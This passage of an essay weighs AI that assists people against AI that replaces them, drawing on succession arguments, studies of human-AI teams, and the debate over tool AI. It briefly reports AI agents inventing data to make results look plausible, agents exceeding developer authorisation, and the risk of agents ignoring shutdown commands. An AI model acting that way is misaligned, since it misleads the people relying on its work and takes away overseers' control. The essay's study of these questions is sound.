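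They also think nobody could prevent this. Inventors tend to discover a technology soon after it becomes possible, and often independently. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman who had never heard of each other found the same way to smelt aluminium. Governments have held back technologies such as nuclear power, which have good substitutes, but not those that give their users a large and quick advantage. When Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, smugglers took the designs abroad.

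Barnett and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than this history supports. They accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and a ten-year delay might be long enough to settle how people without wages would live. Nuclear weapons are one of their main examples, yet after eighty years only nine countries have any. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago argues that people can still choose to develop some technologies ahead of others.

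Even if full automation were inevitable, that would be no reason to speed it up. A start-up that can only bring the date forward does good only if earlier is better. Barnett and colleagues, whose business depends on the answer, think it is, because they expect material abundance and cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives. They write that the benefits will "likely far exceed the costs", but they neither estimate the costs nor explain who would get the benefits.

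The most serious drawback of full automation is that people would lose bargaining power, and Barnett and colleagues do not answer this objection in their essay. A defender could reply that abundance would make sharing cheap, since a tax that took 2 per cent of a vastly larger economy might support everyone in comfort. That reply is reasonable about the cost, but it leaves people in Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap, without the bargaining power to insist on that support.

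Work also gives people purpose and status. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main American union federation, calls it "an essential element of human dignity" in a statement published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). This is less convincing for dull jobs, which many people would give up if they could keep the pay. They might find purpose in their children or a sport instead. People still play chess, although machines have been beating the best players since the 1990s. Status is harder to replace. A surgeon who is no longer needed may enjoy gardening, but strangers will not be grateful to her for it.

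The harm from replacing people varies widely. An AI that diagnoses patients who have no doctor puts nobody out of work. A robot that clears landmines takes away a job that might have killed the person doing it. People who favor AI that assists can accept replacement where the work is not getting done or where it seriously harms the worker, without giving up their position. But such cases do not show that a hospital with good doctors should dismiss them.

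Medical research is a harder case for supporters of AI that assists people. If human researchers were delaying a cure, keeping them in charge would lead to avoidable deaths, which supporters would have to justify. Narrow systems do already speed up research without replacing researchers. AlphaFold, which Dietrich and colleagues count among the great practical successes of AI, predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists decide what to do with the results. Even with much faster AI, trials in patients would take time.

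### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked forward to machines taking over far more than work. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that robots as intelligent as people would be common within fifty years and that a "postbiological" world would follow.

Moravec reasoned that people pass on languages, tools and scientific knowledge as well as genes, and that this cultural inheritance has come to matter more than the biological one. Once machines could carry it and add to it by themselves, it would no longer depend on human bodies. He therefore thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children, who would work for us for a while and then seek their own fortunes while people faded away like aged parents. He thought little would be lost, since the machines would be able to remember almost everything about us.

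He also imagined a way for living people to join them. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a patient's brain and writes a program that behaves exactly as the layer does. The patient, who is awake, switches between the two until she is satisfied that they feel the same. The surgeon then removes the layer and goes on to the next, until the skull is empty and her mind is running on a computer.

Moravec believed the patient would survive because he held that a person is a pattern, not the particular matter that carries it. But if the surgeon made the same program from a scan and left her brain alone, there would be two of her, and the one on the operating table would be as mortal as before. If the program is only a copy in that case, it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn it into her.

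### Sutton's two arguments

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, a method of training machines by trial and error. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why he thinks succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation can make humanity act on a single view of how the world should be run.
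2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton expects the successors to be either AI or people augmented by AI, and the second outcome is close to what Engelbart wanted. Someone who wants to build AI that assists people could therefore accept all four reasons and still work toward a future in which people with very powerful tools are in charge.

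The fourth reason is also less certain than the others. The most intelligent people in a country rarely run it. A gap in intelligence as wide as the one between people and horses would no doubt matter much more, but an intelligent system would still seek power only if power served one of its goals. Dennett thought developers could build systems without such goals. If he was right, people could own a superintelligence without competing with it.

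Whether succession will happen is a separate question from whether it would be good. Death is certain too, and people don't generally treat that as a reason to hasten it. Sutton also separates the two questions. He said that succession could turn out well or badly, and gave reasons for welcoming it other than the claim that it will happen.

Sutton argues that people have been trying to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so building a mind would be a triumph of that effort. He also divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. People who design a mind know how it works and can therefore change it, whereas parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Sutton thinks people should be proud of bringing about this stage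 and are free to regard AIs as their offspring.

Current AI systems do not fit his description well, since developers train them and cannot fully explain how the results work. Patel raised the deeper objection that kinship does not make a successor safe. People who knew that their own descendants would be Nazis, he said, would be quite concerned about handing them power. He suggested giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone accepts. Patel replied that people have never needed such agreement to educate their children well.

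### What living people stand to lose

Sutton also told Patel that any change should be voluntary. The succession he argues for would have trouble meeting that condition, because a single company could build a successor without asking anyone, and eight billion people have no procedure for agreeing to one.

A defender of succession might reply that no generation asks for its parents' consent to take over. But children usually take over gradually, as their parents retire and die, and the parents have had twenty years to influence them. An artificial successor could displace people in the middle of their lives. Sutton pointed out that most people already have little say over governments or atom bombs. That is true of almost any single voter, but voters acting together have removed many governments.

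Sutton asked Patel to set aside the human perspective and take "the point of view of the universe". The philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the same phrase in the nineteenth century for a morality that counts each individual's good equally. By that standard, the people alive now matter as much as any successor, and a successor would matter only if its life could go well or badly for it.

Nobody knows whether an AI could be conscious. Dietrich and colleagues reject both the claim that AIs must be conscious and the more common claim that they cannot be. If AI successors felt nothing, they might build great cities and prove theorems, but no one would enjoy any of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared such a world to a Disneyland without children.

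Conscious successors could also suffer. Dietrich and colleagues argue that a machine with a human-like psychology could suffer as people do and would probably fear death. They therefore think it would be wrong to create one out of curiosity or to avoid being alone in the universe. This is awkward for Moravec and Sutton, because the features that would make a successor worth caring about would also let it have a terrible life.

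The timescales that advocates of successors use are a reason for patience. The stages in Sutton's account lasted billions of years, so waiting a century to find out whether machines have experiences would barely delay the next one, while people who gave up control too early might never be able to take it back. People now living would lose the most from the delay, because they might miss cures that a superintelligence could have found. Their loss is a reason to want powerful machines soon, but it doesn't justify putting those machines in charge.

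### Suleyman's superintelligence in human service

Suleyman wants highly capable AI, but not as a successor to humanity. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he proposes systems that far exceed people in particular fields, such as medicine or clean energy, but have limited autonomy and remain "subordinate". He describes this as AI that amplifies human potential rather than replacing it. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told him that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

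He agrees with supporters of aids that people should set the goals and that AI should support human roles. He prefers systems built for one field mainly because he thinks they are safer. He says that no developer or researcher he has met can explain how people would keep control of a system that goes on improving itself, and he thinks this problem is less severe with narrower systems. His hopes for medicine and economic growth resemble those of Barnett and colleagues. He has almost nothing in common with Moravec and Sutton, since he wants humanity to stay "at the top of the food chain".

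Parts of the proposal conflict. One of his three examples is a cheap AI companion that would help everyone learn, organise their lives and feel supported, but few products would be less specialised. The companion could be general and have little autonomy, as Be My AI does, but it would lose whatever safety comes from keeping to one field. A company could also link several specialised systems until together they did most of what a general one could, much as the insurance office linked its four programs.

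The word "subordinate" raises another problem. In a forum discussion also titled *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, like the essay, one participant fears that developing AI models could become "Factory Farming 2.0". Dietrich and colleagues go further and argue that anyone who builds a human-like artificial worker is building a slave. Suleyman can avoid the charge if his systems have no experiences or wishes to override. He later signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which opposes designing AI that would deserve legal personhood. But nobody can yet test a machine for experiences, so he would have to rely on keeping its design as unlike a mind as possible.

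Suleyman discusses competition more openly than any other pressure on his policy. He admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence may be able to develop faster and operate more freely than his, and he thinks companies and governments will have to coordinate to prevent this. Without coordination, rivals would put the same pressure on his policy as on any other policy of building AI to assist people, and one company's restraint would do little to limit what the others build.

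The policy may last longer in some fields than in others. In medicine, the law in most countries already requires a licensed person to prescribe many drugs, so a rival could not gain much by selling hospitals a system that prescribed them on its own. People also need time to build and test a new battery that an AI system proposes. Software has fewer such barriers, and a company that lets its agents work without approval can gain an advantage within days.

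A law can require a doctor's involvement without making it useful. If Microsoft's system really diagnoses hard cases four times as well as she does, she may do more harm by overruling it than by approving whatever it recommends. But if she catches even a few of its errors without adding too many of her own, the hospital has a medical reason to keep her in charge, regardless of the law.

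## Whether people working with AI do better than AI alone

Researchers can measure whether a doctor corrects more of an AI system's errors than she adds. If she does, AI built to assist doctors can compete on merit with AI built to replace them. If the system does better without her, keeping her in charge adds expense or reduces the number of correct diagnoses, and supporters of assistive AI need another reason to keep her there.

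People often confuse whether AI helps doctors with whether doctors improve on the AI alone. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software should compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. To find out whether its doctors improve the result, it has to compare doctors who have AI with the AI alone. Suppose doctors get 70 per cent of cases right unaided, and 80 per cent with a system that gets 90 per cent right by itself. The company selling the system can truthfully claim that it makes doctors more accurate, even though the system is more accurate without them.

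### When a reviewer helps

Suppose an AI system answers 100 cases and gets 90 right. A reviewer reads every answer and changes those she thinks are wrong. She corrects 6 of the 10 errors but also overturns 8 right answers, so the number of right answers falls to 88. If she overturned only 3 right answers, it would rise to 93.

Catching most of the errors is not enough, because she has nine chances to spoil a right answer for every chance to fix a wrong one. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that she overturns. Together they get this share right:

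*a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *wa*

A person who checks an AI's answers improves on the AI alone only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. This means *c*(1 − *a*) must be larger than *wa*, where *a* is the share of answers the AI gets right, *c* is the share of its errors she corrects, and *w* is the share of its right answers she overturns. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and she corrects 60 per cent of its errors, she must overturn fewer than about 6.7 per cent of its right answers.

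Improving on the AI's answers gets harder as the AI gets better. Suppose a reviewer used to raise the number of right answers from 90 to 93 per hundred cases, and a new version of the AI gets 990 of 1,000 cases right on its own. If she is exactly as good as before, she corrects 6 of the 10 errors but overturns 33 of the 990 right answers, which leaves 963. Her review now removes nearly three right answers per hundred cases. She could overrule the AI less often, but then she would probably miss more of its errors too.

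Counting right answers gives every mistake the same weight. If an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and a reviewer corrects 6 of its errors but adds 8 of her own, the total falls to 88. Patients may still be better off if the 6 were missed cancers and the 8 are unnecessary scans. The reviewer's time also costs money. At $5 a review, checking 100 cases costs $500, so if she instead raised the total from 90 to 93, each additional right answer would cost about $167. A hospital might pay that for a diagnosis, but a shop would not for a product description.

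### How teams lost their advantage in chess

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both players could consult a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers.

In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament admitted any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing the machines and comparing their suggestions. For some years after, people cited chess as proof that a person and a machine together would beat either alone.

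People working with chess programs gradually lost their advantage over programs playing alone. By the late 2010s, the programs were so strong that a person who overruled one usually chose a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players have days to consult their programs, nearly all games between leading players now end in draws.

Chess suits machines unusually well. The program has the full position, the rules never change and everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so a person has no outside knowledge to add. A doctor, however, may know that her patient will not take a drug that makes him drowsy, and a diagnostic system lacks this information unless somebody enters it.

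### Experiments before most people had chatbots

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems did not generate text or images. To put different tests on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

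People working with AI did better than people working alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI, with an effect size of 0.23. On average, an organisation that cared only about performance would have done better to use just the stronger of the two.

That average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, people working with the AI did better than either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, they trailed it by 0.54. One team had found both patterns using the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds in photographs, people were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

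Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine. In the hotel task, participants who changed the machine's answers introduced four more errors per hundred answers than they corrected. In the bird task, they corrected 17 more errors per hundred than they introduced.

The kind of task mattered too. The pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.27, when people chose from a fixed set of answers, but did better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second figure is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the analysis provides little evidence about other ways of sharing the work.

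Workplace studies often don't test AI working alone. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT. The assistant suggested replies that agents could use or ignore. Productivity rose by 14 per cent on average, and Alenezi (2026), in *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, notes that less experienced workers gained most. The study gave good evidence for buying the assistant, but it could not show whether customers still needed the agents, because it did not test the assistant without them.

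### Doctors with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Graders who did not know which doctors had access to GPT-4 scored their reasoning as well as their final diagnoses.

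The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

The doctors therefore had access to a system that outperformed them and gained almost nothing from it. They may have stuck to their first idea when the model disagreed, or asked it poor questions. Only 8 of the 50 used such tools every week, while the researchers had refined the prompt they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone. The trial did not test these explanations. The task was also easier for a machine than real practice is, because clinicians had already examined the patients and written up the relevant facts.

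*From Tool to Teammate* tested whether a better way of working together would help. Seventy clinicians used a specially built GPT system. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when it went second, compared with 75 per cent with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, which was not significantly different from either arrangement. The new process improved the clinicians' scores, but there was still no sign that they did better than the AI alone.

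AI also helped doctors decide how to manage patients' care. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 doctors worked through five cases, and half of the doctors used GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 were again compared with doctors who had no AI. They scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

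The strongest medical results come from narrower tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. The AI assisted the radiologists but also replaced much of their reading. The trial did not test AI reading the scans alone.

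Sánchez suggests that AI helps with scans because a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is plausible but untested, and a machine may also be able to give easily checked answers alone. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, an automated system for detecting eye disease met its accuracy targets without a specialist checking its results.

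### The same pattern with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, with almost entirely different studies. They used AI agents to find and read the research, and their October release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI beat people alone by 0.53. Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

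Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether a person working with AI does better than the AI alone. The pair's shortfall relative to the AI alone looks larger than the 0.23 in the earlier analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown.

Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. People also improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answer, although explanations made no clear difference in the earlier analysis. The experiments were very different, so something else about them could explain these patterns. The agents that read the papers could also have made mistakes, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

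### Programmers and their agents

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The 16 developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which to allow AI. For those tasks, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Even so, the developers thought afterwards that AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time.

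The result may depend on how well people know the code. A year earlier, in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a single task and found that Google's internal AI tools made them about 21 per cent faster.

METR (2026) then repeated the trial of open-source developers with tools from late 2025 and 57 people, ten of them from the original group. Those ten were about 18 per cent faster with AI and the newcomers about 4 per cent faster, though both results are also consistent with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it, and one avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. The true gain was therefore probably larger, and the slowdown found in early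 2025 is a poor guide to how AI affects programmers' speed now.

People who direct several agents can produce far more than one person could alone. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the public code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Three AI models estimated that, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor's work would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents have more than doubled the output of researchers at Anthropic, though some of his colleagues disagree. But the more of the work agents do, the less such figures show how much the people contribute, because someone with ten agents would outproduce someone with none even if she added nothing herself.

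In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired three qualified workers for each of 16 tasks, such as analysing a company's data or designing a logo. They gave the same tasks to the AI agents ChatGPT Agent, Manus and OpenHands, the last of which ran on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The agents' work was worse, and they sometimes invented data to produce a plausible result. But they took at least 88 per cent less time and cost 90 to 96 per cent less. At such prices, an employer might choose an agent without believing that it does better work.

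The workers could use their own AI tools. Those who used AI for particular steps were 24.3 per cent more efficient, while those who handed over whole tasks were slowed by 17.7 per cent, largely because they had to check and repair the results. The workers chose for themselves how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result is still plausible, because a mistake in one step is easier to find than one somewhere in a finished product.

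### What happened when a company reviewed less

A software company has since unintentionally run something close to a test of the reviewer's value. In June 2025 its technology chief asked engineers to double their output of *pull requests*, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor and then mainly Claude Code, in a period when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

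Output per developer roughly doubled within ten months, and by the end AI had written about 90 per cent of pull requests. The number of reviewers grew much more slowly, so each reviewer's load also doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewers checked rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

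After people began reviewing less, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise. It should have risen if human reviewers had been catching many serious errors. Perhaps human review had added little, the AI reviewers were a good substitute, or the damage takes longer to appear. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out some harm, because their measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain.

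Other projects have kept more human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Throughout the period studied, people reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI authorship. The rate for changes written with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between contributors.

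Human reviewers increasingly use AI too. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. A person who approves AI-written code after reading an AI's summary is a weaker check than one who reads the code, because the AI that wrote the code and the AI that summarised it may miss the same problem.

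### Loss of skill

A person who improves on an AI's results today may stop doing so if she relies on its help and gets out of practice. This is an objection to assistive AI itself.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres as they looked for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of unaided examinations in the three months before the change and 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

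The patients or the season may have differed between the two periods, and three months is too short to show a lasting loss. Sánchez searched the medical literature in July and August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided skill after they had used AI.

Even if the loss is real, patients could still gain overall. In a separate randomised trial with 685 patients, a similar AI system raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. If a clinic always has the system, it may not matter much that its doctors do worse without it. It does matter when the system breaks down or when the doctor's job is to catch its errors. The reviewer who raised the total from 90 to 93 corrected six errors and spoiled three right answers. If lack of practice leaves her able to correct only three errors and she still spoils three right answers, the total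 goes back to 90 and the hospital has no reason to pay her to review.

Experience seems to help people resist bad advice. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 20 per cent of the time, and the most experienced 46 per cent. When it was correct, both groups were right about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real system would get wrong, but judging by these figures, correcting six errors in ten seems optimistic.

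Beginners risk never acquiring the skill at all. Alenezi cites a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education. About two-thirds of the studies reported that relying too much on AI led to superficial learning.

*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* is more optimistic and predicts that AI will amplify doctors' expertise. It cites a review that found doctors and AI together outperform either alone. Both analyses by Vaccaro and her colleagues found the opposite on average, so this optimism needs evidence from particular tasks.

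Remedies have had mixed results. Forty-four doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned less accurately when researchers planted errors in a model's advice. The study had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. In one version of *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors formed their own view before seeing the AI's. This at least makes them practise, and it produced no significant loss of accuracy, but the trial measured only their diagnoses and didn't test whether their skills lasted. Sánchez also proposes regularly testing doctors without AI, which would at least reveal a decline in skill.

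### Which tasks still favour the pair

The case for keeping a person is strongest where she knows something relevant that the AI does not, and can tell when it matters. This was true of the people who identified birds, and is true of a programmer who knows what her company has promised its customers. The case is also strong where the work divides naturally between the person and the AI. In a colonoscopy, the AI highlights possible growths while the doctor guides the instrument, and the AI could not do the examination alone. The case may also be strong in creative work, since the person often decides what counts as a good result, but there is little evidence of a gain.

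The case for pairing people with AI is weakest when the task is to choose from a fixed set of answers and the AI is already more accurate than the person. A person reviewing the AI's answers can affect accuracy only by changing them, and those changes are more likely to do harm than good.

The number of tasks in each group depends on the models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the agents that Wang and colleagues tested in 2025 have successors. Better models probably make some of the failures in these studies out of date, including the slowdown among programmers and perhaps the invented data. But they do not remove the weakness of human-AI pairs, because if people help mainly where they are better than the machine, each improvement in AI should leave fewer such tasks. The pattern has held for both older and generative systems, but none of these studies compares the strongest agents of late 2026,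 working alone, with experts using them on real jobs.

A hospital also has to know which performer is better before it can choose one. Hundreds of American hospitals used a system to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. An independent study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the system missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors working with the system hadn't recognised how poor it was, because each of them saw its alerts one patient at a time.

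## Whether a capable AI can be kept a tool

*Tool AI* is AI that developers deliberately limit in autonomy, generality or both, so that people keep control of it. Researchers have argued since at least 2012 about whether a very capable system would stay under control in this way. A hospital, for example, has to make its software wait for its doctors, even if the doctors improve on the software's work. This is easy if the software only lists diagnoses. If it can also order tests and prescribe drugs, every wait takes time, and eventually somebody will suggest letting the software act without waiting.

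### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre takes AGI to stand for autonomy (independence of action), generality (the range of tasks a system can take on) and intelligence (how well it does them). He places systems with high levels of all three in what he calls the "triple-intersection". In early 2025, he urged developers not to build such systems for now and to build tools instead.

He would spare developers the strictest legal liability if one of the three properties is "lacking or guaranteed to be manageable". This is looser than a rule that a system may have at most two of them, because a system could be strong in all three and still qualify if its developer could guarantee control over one. He also doesn't treat systems that combine only two as safe. He says they would take major efforts to manage, and he uses the chainsaw as an example of a tool that is dangerous.

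Here is how four kinds of system compare:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | Low | Low | High in its field |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| Driverless car | High | Low | High in its field |
| Coding agent | High if the user allows it | Hard to say | High |

AlphaFold is easy to keep as a tool because it can only predict molecular structures and does nothing with them. Aguirre notes that a driverless car, despite its seemingly narrow task, needs extensive knowledge of the world beyond driving before it is reliable enough for the road. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the street expects a child to follow it.

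Coding agents are harder to classify. Aguirre lists "advanced coding assistants" among his examples of tools, which made sense when a programmer accepted or rejected most of their suggestions. An agent that works for hours by itself is much more autonomous. It may also be more general than it looks, because the software it writes and runs can trade shares, send emails or control a robot. An agent that is good enough at programming can therefore do work in most other fields.

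The chatbot is the most awkward case for the proposal because people use it more than any other kind of tool. Aguirre would allow a very capable, general system as long as it was passive. But he admits in a footnote that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. In a table of abilities that AI still lacked, he gave developers a 90 per cent chance of reaching human-level agency by combining existing models with known techniques.

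He suggests two ways to resist this. Developers could train systems to be short-sighted, with little ability to plan, or build "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Such an oracle might tell a shop owner how sales of a coat depend on its price, but not what price to set. But the owner, or a program, could easily work out the best price from that answer.

Many AI systems were also tools only because they were not good enough to be anything else. Aguirre writes that general AI worked mainly as an assistant partly by design, but largely because developers could not trust it with complex actions. He calculates that to finish a 20-step task half the time, when every step must go right, a system needs to be about 97 per cent reliable at each step. For 200 steps, it needs to be about 99.7 per cent reliable. A company whose system falls short of that keeps a person involved whatever its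 principles are, and has to decide whether to continue doing so only once the system is reliable enough.

Aguirre asks for guarantees that limit what systems with some autonomy can do. By a guarantee, he means a number, such as the probability that an agent will ignore a shutdown command, and a reason to believe it. Instructions alone do not provide such a guarantee, and in 2026 AI developers disclosed several incidents in which agents did more than the developers had authorised. Aguirre hopes for mathematical proofs that a program has certain properties. Engineers can now prove simple properties of short programs, but they cannot produce such proofs for a large AI model.

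A partial version may be possible, because the program that surrounds a model is much simpler than the model. The online shop could give its coding agent an account without permission to delete customer records, and engineers could check that restriction thoroughly. They would then know that the agent could not erase the orders through that account, but not whether it would use its remaining permissions sensibly.

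*Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools at the website Keep The Future Human, calls such systems "probably manageable", at least while they stay about as powerful as the leading systems of early 2025. Leading systems are considerably more capable now, so even if that judgement was right then, it may not cover the tools developers could build today.

### Karnofsky's route planner and Gwern's reply

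In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about superintelligent machines pursuing goals of their own. Karnofsky thought the group had overlooked an alternative, tool AI, and gave Google Maps as an example. It calculates and displays a good route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. He saw no reason why a far more intelligent system could not work the same way.

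In his account, a tool and an agent both start by using the available data to calculate which action would score best on some measure, such as journey length. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user what it found, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives. Like the machines that Dennett later described, a tool would not want anything, so it would have no reason to resist its user.

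This makes the difference between a tool and an agent very small. Suppose the online shop has 500 winter coats to clear, and its owner asks a chatbot what to do. It suggests cutting the price to $40, and she decides whether to do it. An employee then writes a short program that sends the chatbot the latest sales figures, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step and repeats. The program cuts the price, emails old customers, and buys advertisements when the emails stop bringing in sales. The chatbot is unchanged and still only gives advice, but the chatbot and the program together are an agent. Programmers call such a program a *wrapper* or *scaffold*.

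Checking an AI's advice is also often harder than the example of maps suggests. A driver can see at a glance that a route goes roughly the right way, and if it turns out badly, she loses half an hour. A company owner who receives a 200-step plan for reorganising the business may be unable to tell whether it is good or disastrous, however clearly the system explains it.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that incentives will tend to turn tools into agents even if nobody sets out to build agents. Part of the argument is economic. Systems that don't have to wait for a person are faster and cheaper, so customers will prefer them, and for some work a tool is no use at all. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, gives the example of a driverless taxi, which could not serve the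 public if passengers had to specify every action and has no time to consult anybody in the second before a collision.

The other part of the argument is about learning. A tool learns from whatever data its developers supply, while an agent can choose the example it would learn most from, run an experiment to settle a question, look something up, or spend longer on a hard problem. Gwern concluded that agents would be more intelligent than tools as well as quicker, so a developer who insisted on a pure tool would have an inferior product.

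Later progress supports some of this. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than models that answered immediately. By Aguirre's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, while its early reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 78 and 88 per cent. These models choose their own intermediate steps, which is the kind of freedom Gwern had in mind.

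But a person can ask o3 a question, read the answer and do nothing about it. The model improved by gaining more control over how it worked on a problem, which did not require letting it spend the user's money. AlphaGo likewise became better than any person at the board game Go partly by playing against itself, and it is still harmless. Gwern's argument about learning is therefore a good reason to expect developers to train systems as agents, but a weaker reason to expect that people must use them as agents. Still, a system that acts in the real world will gather experience that a passive one cannot.

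The way researchers measure progress adds to the pressure to make AI more autonomous. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Combodied Agents* that for both software agents and robots, progress has come to mean longer tasks, more reliable action and less human supervision. By that standard, an agent looks more capable the more work it takes away from people. A developer who built an excellent tool that stopped to let a person make every important decision would get little credit for that feature.

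### What it costs to ask permission

Suppose an agent can do a task in 200 steps and 20 minutes. If a person spends two minutes approving each step, the approvals add 400 minutes, and the task takes seven hours. Many people could do the task themselves in less time than it takes to supervise the agent.

Faster agents make supervision a greater disadvantage, because people who have stopped checking get almost all the benefit of each improvement in speed. If a new version of the agent needs 10 minutes instead of 20, a supervised task falls from 420 minutes to 410, and its user will hardly notice. A rival who does not ask for approval gets the result in half the time.

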